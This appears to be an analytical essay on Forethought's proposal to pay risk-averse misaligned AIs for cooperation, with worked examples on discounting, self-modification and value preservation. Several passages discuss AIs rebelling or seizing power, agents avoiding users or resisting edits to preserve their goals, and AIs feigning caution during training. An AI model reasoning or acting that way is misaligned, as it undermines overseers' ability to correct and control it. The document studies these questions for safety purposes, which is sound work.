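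Suppose a misaligned AI with CARA preferences and α = 0.01 thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it an enormous fortune and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. Its utility from x dollars, 1 − e^(−0.01x), never rises above 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393 (Forethought gives about $394). A risk-neutral AI would cooperate only for more than half the fortune, even if payment were certain.

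In general, if p is the AI's probability of being paid and q its probability of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed

x = (1/α) ln[ p / (p − q) ]

If p is 90% and q is 50%, a payment of $81 is enough to get the AI to cooperate. If q is as large as p, no payment is certain to be enough. If α is 0.000001, the payment needed in the original example rises to $3.94 million. Developers can also make an AI too cautious. If α is above about 0.07, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

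The price also depends on how the AI discounts. Forethought calculates that, for an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as a wage of about ten cents a day, or a single payment of $633 in five years. At 50% a year, the single payment would have to be almost $3,000. The failure rate can be counted twice here as well. If the AI discounts at 10% because it doubts that people will pay, the 51% already includes that doubt.

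Forethought also argues that the training would change the AI's values rather than its beliefs. An AI that wants paperclips, values each one equally, and knows that every dollar buys the same number will be risk-neutral about dollars if it acts rationally. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change what it wants, mislead it about what money can buy, or make it irrational. The last two would harm its performance on other tasks, so training is most likely to change what it wants.

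This overlooks beliefs that would do no harm elsewhere. The AI could learn that offers of huge prizes in training are usually tests, or that people rarely honour them. Such a belief might be true, and it would make the AI refuse large gambles throughout its training without changing its goals. If the AI later found an opportunity to seize power and recognised it as real, it would have no reason left to be cautious. This possibility isn't ruled out by the experiments with Qwen and other models, in which caution learned at low stakes carried over only partly to high stakes.

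### Why CARA and not Buchak's theory

Forethought prefers CARA to rank-dependent theories, the family that includes Buchak's, partly because CARA utility is bounded above. An agent that values money linearly and has r(p) = p² treats a 50% chance of W dollars as worth W/4, so it would give up a sure $500 for a 50% chance of anything above $2,000. No modest payment would be worth more to it than a 50% chance of acquiring the universe's resources. However, a designer could also give Buchak's agent a bounded utility function, so this is mainly an argument for bounded utility.

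CARA has a clearer advantage when gambles are repeated. For independent gambles, a CARA agent's certainty equivalents add up. At α = 0.01 a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, so a hundred flips are worth about $3,800, and the agent prefers a sure $40 each time whether it considers the flips singly or together. An agent with Buchak's risk function may refuse one flip and accept a hundred. That matters for AI systems, because thousands of copies of one model may face similar choices and treat them as a single large one. (Whether an AI that can change itself would keep its CARA preferences is a further question.)

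CARA is also easier to train. The gamble a CARA agent should choose doesn't depend on its existing wealth, so trainers can grade the AI's choices without knowing whether it counts other copies' money as its own.

### Objections to risk-averse AIs

Risk aversion gives an AI no reason to hold back if it is sure a rebellion would succeed. With $800 guaranteed, the example AI has a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. Critics reply that a sufficiently powerful AI may reach that level, and that taking control would then be the cautious option because it would stop people from interfering later. In its essay, Forethought accepts that payment can't restrain such an AI, but hopes that weaker AIs will first reveal their misalignment and help make their successors safe.

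Other critics would prefer misaligned AIs to be bold, because an AI that tries to seize power too early and fails gives people clear evidence of the danger. A cautious AI might wait, or be too suspicious to accept a deal. Thornley answers that an AI would try only if it had a real chance of success, so getting evidence this way would mean running a large risk, and that deals could also produce evidence. For example, people could give an AI money to donate to a particular charity and see whether it spent the money on something else.

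A more technical worry is that CARA utility is bounded above but not below, so very bad outcomes dominate the agent's decisions. In one of the essay's examples, an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. A CARA agent that cared about human welfare might refuse a valuable instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to end humanity to prevent a worse fate.

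Forethought replies that payment can help here too. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling lowers the chance to 10%, while cooperating leaves it at 20%. But in 51% of the cases where catastrophe strikes, the cooperating AI has $394 to spend on reducing the damage, which makes the catastrophe only about 2% as bad on the CARA curve. The weighted total is 9.8% plus about 2% of 10.2%, or just under 10%, so the AI still cooperates. This depends on the money arriving during a catastrophe and still buying as much as it did before. The essay concedes that some instructions could raise a very small risk a thousandfold, in which case payment would not be enough. It therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare.

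An outsider might also try to bribe a risk-averse AI. But if the AI thinks the outsider is less than 50% likely to pay, a 51% chance of $394 from its developer is better than anything the outsider can offer. This defence relies on the developer being more trustworthy than the outsider, so even one broken promise by the developer could seriously weaken it.

### Taking risks on someone else's behalf

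An AI that is cautious with its own money may be a poor manager of other people's. Forethought compares it to a hedge fund trader, who is risk-averse about her own wealth but has a bonus designed to make her take more risk with the fund's. The same can be done for an AI by choosing its pay P so that its utility rises in a straight line with the user's profit Y:

1 − e^(−αP) = βY, so P = −(1/α) ln(1 − βY)

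With α = 0.01 and β = 0.005 per dollar, a profit of $50 earns the AI about $29 and a profit of $100 earns it about $69. Doubling the profit more than doubles the pay, which exactly offsets the AI's risk aversion, so it is indifferent between a sure $50 for the user and an even chance of $100. With a similar rule, trainers can pay an AI according to its ordinary training rewards while also teaching it to be risk-averse. The AI can't learn risk aversion this way from tasks that can only succeed or fail unless it can also bet on the result, because without bets any agent maximises its chance of success.

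Most users are not risk-neutral either, so developers have to decide whose risk attitude an assistant should follow. It could act as the user's proxy and copy her attitude as closely as possible, or it could be more like an off-the-shelf tool, with an attitude its developers have fixed or kept within limits.

The argument for making an assistant a proxy for its user's risk attitude is that it can wrong her by gambling more than she would accept, even if the gamble succeeds. But a proxy for a reckless user is also reckless, which can harm other people and expose the developer to lawsuits. It may also be unclear who is responsible for a loss that neither the user nor the developer intended. Developers can address both concerns by having the assistant follow the user's risk attitude within a reasonable range, which can be narrower when other people bear the losses.

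A proxy also has to learn the user's attitude. It could imitate her real choices, ask her to describe herself, or have her choose between hypothetical lotteries. Research in behavioural economics suggests that real choices are a better guide than hypothetical ones, and that people's general self-descriptions are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. Developers rarely have enough good data to fit a precise curve to each user, so sorting people into a few standard classes, as financial advisers do, may work better. This favours the tool over the close copy.

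Another problem with imitation is that a user's cautious choices may come from her beliefs. Suppose that, like the loaded-coin agent, she is risk-neutral but will pay only $38 for a flip that pays $100 on heads. An assistant that assumes she knows the coin is fair will infer that she has CARA preferences with α = 0.01. If it later finds a gamble with a true 38% chance of paying $100, she would want it to pay up to $38. It will pay only about $27, because it mistook her doubt about the coin for a dislike of risk and now applies that dislike on top of the lower odds.

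The assistant should copy the user's caution only where it reflects what she wants. If the caution comes from a mistaken forecast or an arithmetic error, she would presumably prefer the assistant to use the correct figures. The assistant can often find out where the caution comes from by telling her the odds and the average payoff before she chooses. If she still wants the safe option, that is much better evidence of her attitude to risk than the choices she made without that information.

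## Changing an agent's discounting or risk attitude

Telling a user the true odds removes her caution only if the caution came from a belief. The same applies when developers want to change how an AI discounts the future. If it discounts because it overestimates its chance of breaking down, they can show it the maintenance records, which it has good reason to read because better forecasts help it get what it already wants. If it discounts because it cares less about later outcomes, the records make no difference. The developers then have to edit its utility function, and the AI may have a reason to stop them.

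### Why an agent might resist

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its utility function, because it is more likely to achieve its goals if its future self pursues them too. Nick Bostrom later made a similar argument. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.95 from pure time preference, and its developers plan to raise this to 0.99. Offered 5 units of reward now or 10 in twenty steps, the edited agent would wait for the 10. The present agent values those 10 at 3.6, so by its own standard it would lose 1.4 units each time the edited agent made this choice. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of Omohundro's claim: an agent that rewrites itself only when the rewrite scores strictly higher by its present standard will change neither its utility function nor its discounting.

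The argument requires the agent to predict that its later actions will follow from whatever utility function it has by then, and to judge those actions by the function it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent does both. In one of the paper's examples, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility permanently to 1. If it judges the future by the function it will have then, it types the command and loses interest in chess. Such an agent would presumably also raise its own discount factor, because its future rewards would then add up to more.

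An agent that fails to foresee the effect of an edit has no reason to resist it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that should collect diamonds but has a faulty reward function that rewards it for collecting rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent walks past them. An agent that foresees the correction and judges it by its present function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Another agent plans as if its present function will control all its later actions. It sees no benefit in avoiding the user, so the user corrects its function and it collects diamonds. Developers could make a discount rate adjustable in the same way, but the agent would then do nothing to protect the rate from accidental changes either.

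Even an agent that meets both conditions resists only some edits. In a simulation from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent blocks a change to its reward function only if the change would make its successor act differently. So an agent that never expects to choose between rewards more than ten steps apart has little reason to resist an edit that affects only such choices. The incentive to resist also depends on the agent's current discount rate. If γ is 0.5, anything twenty steps away has about a millionth of its full weight, so the agent would give up almost nothing to prevent an edit scheduled for then. A patient agent has much more to lose from becoming impatient. All else equal, it should be easier to make an impatient agent patient than to make a patient agent impatient.

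### Fixing the reference date

The goal-preservation argument gives an agent that doesn't discount exponentially a reason to change its discounting. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2008 post, one reader imagined an agent that gives full weight to benefits within the next year, half weight to those between one and a hundred years away, and no weight to anything later. Suppose that at the start of 2030 this agent considers two rewards, 10 units in the middle of 2035 or 15 units in the middle of 2037. Both get half weight, so they are worth 5 and 7.5, and the agent prefers to wait for the 15. By the middle of 2035 the first reward has full weight and the second still has half, so the agent will take the 10.

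If the agent can rewrite itself in 2030, it should replace "now" in its utility function with "the start of 2030". In 2035 it will then still give both rewards half weight and wait for the 15. But the rewrite also fixes the end of its horizon at 2130, so nothing that happens from then on will matter to it, whereas the original agent would have kept caring about the next hundred years. The 2030 agent accepts this because it gives no weight to anything after 2130.

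Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, work out the same change for a hyperbolic discounter that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it would rather have 30 on Wednesday (worth 10) than 16 on Tuesday (worth 8). On Tuesday it would switch, since the 16 would be worth 16 and the 30 only 15. To prevent this, it can change its weights on Monday to

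1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two rewards are again worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

The change also makes the agent far more patient as time passes. Before the change, the agent would wait a day only for at least twice as much. Ninety-nine days after it, the agent will wait a day for 1% more. *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012) observes that the agent's discounting flattens out over the rest of its life. An observer might think the agent had learned to trust its payers or had acquired new values, but it is still acting on the values it had on one particular Monday.

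Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might not make the change. Its designers may have blocked it, or the AI may dislike changing itself. It may delay to hide its abilities from humans, or because it is in a hurry to capture resources. Relativity also complicates the change, because a copy that returns from a fast journey will have counted fewer days since it was made. The AI might instead control its future self in a way that might be worse for developers than the change itself, such as by making that self less intelligent so that it defers to the earlier self's plan.

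An agent could also remove the conflict by accepting its future selves' preferences, and abramdemski thinks people who "live in the present" do something like this. Miller and Yampolskiy reply that an agent that accepted those preferences would already have them. This is true if a utility function includes everything the agent cares about. But an agent could still care partly about letting its later selves decide, which would give it less reason to fix the date.

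### Planning around future selves

Fixing the date works because it meets the condition for time consistency that Lattimore and Hutter proved: an agent's weights at every age must be a constant multiple of its original weights. Once the date is fixed, the weights stay the same. The original weights can have any shape, so an agent that cares about everything before a fixed date and nothing afterwards is also consistent. Lattimore and Hutter also show that if the weights change only slightly from one step to the next, perhaps through rounding errors, the agent loses little by its original standard.

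An agent whose horizon moves forward with it can end up with no reward at all. In one example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows as it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 would collect 4/5 at the fourth step.

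If an agent can't change its weights, Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it treat its future selves as other players in a game. Suppose it can take 4 units of reward now or go on to a second step. If it goes on, it gets 1 unit immediately. At the second step it can take 3 units and stop, or take 1 unit and then get 3 more at the third step. Its present weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the options are worth:

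- 2 × 4 = 8 for taking the 4 units now
- 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 for going on and stopping at the second step
- 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 for going on to the third step

A naive agent would continue, hoping to get the 9. But at the second step, its weights will be 3 for that step and 1 for the third. It will then assign a value of 9 to stopping and 6 to continuing, so it will stop. An agent that foresees this should take the 4 units now.

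Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, there is always such a plan that no later self has a reason to abandon. There may be more than one. The agent with the two-step horizon has two such plans, collecting at any odd step or collecting at any even step, because it should wait if it expects to collect at the next step and collect now otherwise. The first plan gives it 1/2 immediately, and the second gives it 2/3 a step later. In this case the first self can choose the second plan because it moves first, but Lattimore and Hutter regard the general problem of choosing between such plans as a further reason to avoid time-inconsistent discounting.

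### Bargains between selves

Yudkowsky said that non-exponential discounting forces an agent to "wage war" against its future selves. One reader replied that an agent's successive selves don't have to fight, just as people with different goals don't have to. If the person in Yudkowsky's example foresees that she will pay a second dollar to switch back, she won't pay the first. The reader added that the selves could bargain with each other or make commitments that a third party enforces.

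The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day would benefit from such a commitment. On day 0 it wants to wait for $110 on day 31, but it knows that on day 30 it will take $100 instead. Suppose it signs a contract to pay a neighbour $11 on day 31 if it takes the $100. On day 30, taking the $100 is then worth 100 − 11/1.2, or about $90.80, and waiting is worth 110/1.2, or about $91.70. The agent therefore waits and doesn't have to pay the neighbour.

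But the contract only binds the agent if the neighbour refuses to renegotiate. On day 30 the agent would pay him $5 to cancel it, since $95 now is better than $91.70. He would gain too, because he gets nothing if the agent waits. An agent that can rewrite itself doesn't need to rely on anyone else. Such a bargain supports the reader's claim that the selves need not waste money fighting each other, but it gives the earlier self less control than a rewrite, so a capable agent may still prefer the rewrite.

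### Caution about each act

An agent that judges each act cautiously has a similar reason to change. Suppose it scores every act by the square root of the number of lives the act saves. It prefers a 90% chance of saving one life, which scores 0.9, to a 50% chance of saving three, which scores about 0.87. If it faces ten such choices, it will take the safer option each time and save an average of nine lives, rather than the fifteen it would save on average by always taking the riskier option.

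Now suppose the agent can choose, in a single act, how it will make all ten choices. The effect of that act is the total number of lives saved, so it takes the square root of the total. The safer plan has an average score of about 3.00 and the riskier plan about 3.82. By its present standard, the agent should therefore turn itself into one that cares about the total instead of the effect of each act.

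This change resembles fixing a reference date. The original agent started its count of lives at zero for every act, while the new one started its count at zero only once, when it changed. The new agent is still risk-averse, because the square root flattens as the total grows. But a single choice now makes only a small difference to a large total, and the curve is nearly straight across that difference, so the agent behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral. Developers who had tested its caution on single choices would find that most of it had disappeared.

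### Would a CARA agent keep its preferences?

Constant absolute risk aversion avoids this problem. If X and Y are independent gambles, then

E[e^(−α(X + Y))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αY)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a CARA agent's certainty equivalent for a combination of independent gambles is the sum of its certainty equivalents for each one. Forethought uses this fact and others to argue that reasoning would not lead an AI to abandon CARA preferences.

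A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together are certain to leave it worse off. Because CARA agents maximise expected utility, they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and are immune to the usual pumps. Other forms of caution don't have this protection. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) points out that an agent that penalises variance is time-inconsistent, because variance isn't linear in the probabilities.

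For example, suppose an agent values a gamble at its average minus 0.05 times its variance. The agent gets nothing if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent can choose between a sure $10 and an even chance of $6 or $20. Before the toss, the plan to take the $10 is worth 3.75 to the agent and the plan to gamble is worth about 3.16, so it plans to take the $10. After heads, the $10 is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 10.55, so the agent gambles. The plan already allowed for heads, so the result of the toss gave the agent no reason to abandon it. For a CARA agent, tails adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so it can't change which one the agent prefers.

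According to the long-run argument, a cautious agent should accept a favourable gamble if it will face the gamble many times. Suppose a button gives a 60% chance of winning a dollar and a 40% chance of losing one. A hundred presses gain $20 on average and lose money less than 2% of the time. A CARA agent with α = 0.5 values one press at about −$0.05 and a hundred at about −$4.63, so it refuses both. The agent has no reason to reconsider refusing one press just because it also refuses a hundred, even though refusing a hundred may look foolish.

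The many-copies argument is the same, except that many copies of an agent each face the gamble once. Forethought again answers that a CARA agent that refuses the single gamble also refuses the whole set. This holds only if the gambles are independent. Suppose ten copies with α = 0.01 care equally about each other's money, and each is offered either a sure $30 or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. With ten separate coins, the flips are worth about $380 in total, and the copies should take them. If one coin decides all ten payoffs, the flips are worth only about $69 in total, and the copies should take the sure $300.

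Copies can also hedge. If two of them bet on opposite sides of one coin, they are certain to get $100 between them. They should prefer this to a sure $40 each, although either one alone would take the $40 over the bet. In both cases the copies' choices depend on what the others do, but their utility function stays the same, and they need only apply it to their combined wealth.

These tests show that a CARA agent can't be argued out of its preferences on grounds of inconsistency, but it may have other reasons to change them. CARA utility falls very steeply for losses. With α = 0.01, the agent would pay up to $540 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, which makes it an easy target for threats. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI open to blackmail might gain by visibly changing its utility function so that it disliked giving in. A CARA agent has an unusually strong reason to do this, though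 it could keep the rest of its caution.

Whether CARA is stable also depends on why the AI has that curve. If an AI values every paperclip equally and is cautious about dollars only because it thinks large sums buy few extra paperclips, learning the real price will end its caution. Real AIs can also only approximate CARA, which makes some of their choices inconsistent. Forethought replies that these inconsistencies come from computational limits, so an AI couldn't remove them by changing its preferences. That seems right for an AI that already aims at the CARA curve. But an AI with a looser habit of caution could make its choices consistent by adopting either CARA or risk neutrality, and the argument doesn't show which it would choose.

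### Planting a belief

Developers might try to make an AI impatient or cautious by giving it a false belief, but the effect tends to wear off as the AI gathers evidence. Suppose they want a patient agent to favour quick rewards, so they train it to be 95% sure that its chance of being shut down at each step is 5%, and 5% sure that the chance is 1%, which is the true figure. Each step it survives is slight evidence for the lower figure, and after a hundred steps the evidence favours that figure by a factor of (0.99/0.95)^100, or about 62. The agent's confidence in the 5% figure has then fallen to about 24%, and it has lost most of its impatience.

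An AI that keeps no memories between tasks would lose the false belief more slowly, but it could still come across the truth in a document or a search. It also has a reason to look for the truth, because the false belief leads it to choices that are bad by its own standards. By those same standards, it would lose by letting someone edit its values.

A true belief doesn't have this weakness. Forethought advises against making fake offers of payment to AIs, because capable AIs will probably detect them, and recommends building a long record of real payments instead. The AI that would cooperate for $81 was 90% sure of being paid. If it finds out that many earlier offers were fake and becomes only 50% sure, which is also its chance of a successful rebellion, no sum is certain to be enough.

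### Documents about the world and descriptions of a character

Forethought suggests two ways of making an AI risk-averse without offering it any gambles. Developers could write risk aversion into its constitution and train it on that, or train it on synthetic documents that describe AIs as risk-averse. The second method relies on evidence that AIs partly act out what they believe AIs are like.

These documents describe the world, but unlike a document claiming that a coin is loaded, they can become true of an AI because it reads them. If an AI reads that AIs are cautious and becomes cautious as a result, its own behaviour confirms the belief. Evidence about other AIs could still change that belief. If the AI later read many accounts of AIs taking large risks, it might conclude that it was bolder than it had thought.

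A trained character doesn't depend on a claim about the world in this way, so it should survive new information better. The experiments so far offer only indirect support. Dhoot and colleagues' students stayed cautious after the constitution was removed from their prompts, but their degree of caution varied with the question format. Forethought also cites a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which one pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. Training can therefore instil the disposition quickly, but the experiment doesn't show that it lasts, and a similar number of examples of bold choices might remove it just as quickly. A direct comparison would give one model the documents and another the character, then expose both to contrary evidence and to further training on unrelated tasks.

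Character training can also change more than developers intend. Forethought warns that a cautious character may also be timid, unambitious or easily satisfied. The impatience that Dhoot and colleagues found in their students fits this warning. Forethought suggests testing for such side effects and, if necessary, adding documents about cautious characters with better traits.

The timing of the training matters because an AI that already wants vast resources, and understands that it is in training, may pretend to be cautious to preserve its goals. Forethought therefore hopes that developers can instil risk aversion before the AI has long-term goals and understands its situation. The experiment with 32 examples gives some evidence that this is possible.

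### Edits an agent would accept

If the training succeeds, the agent has a reason to preserve its new disposition, including any mistakes in it. Suppose developers set α at 0.1 and find that the AI prefers a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. They want to lower α to 0.01 so that the AI will prefer the chance of earning $394. At the current α, the AI assigns an expected utility of about 0.63 to the theft and 0.51 to the option it would choose after the change, so it has a reason to resist the change.

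Designers could compensate the AI for accepting the change. For discounting, the post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* proposes changing the utility function of an AI whose discounting extends into the past, and compensating it for the utility it would lose. In the example with α, if the edit affects only that one choice, a sure $2.70 is enough. The sum is small because the AI is so risk-averse that its first few dollars matter a great deal to it. An edit that affected many choices, or exposed the AI to large losses, would require more compensation. The designers also have to get the amount right, because an AI that expects to gain from an edit has a reason to provoke one.

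Another approach is to make the discount rate something the agent has beliefs about, instead of one of its values. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that try to maximise the reward function their user intends, and treat what the user tells them as evidence about it. In the paper's example with rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. For this kind of agent, the right discount rate is also a fact about the user that it doesn't yet know. If a developer tells it to be more patient, it changes its estimate of what she wants and has no reason to protect its old rate.

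But an agent like this can ignore a correction that it considers uninformative, and it may misjudge whether a correction is informative if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express what they want. If it is already nearly certain that its user discounts at 5% a year, it may treat her request for a lower rate as a slip. It may also value information about her preferences enough to get it in ways she would object to, such as interrogating her.
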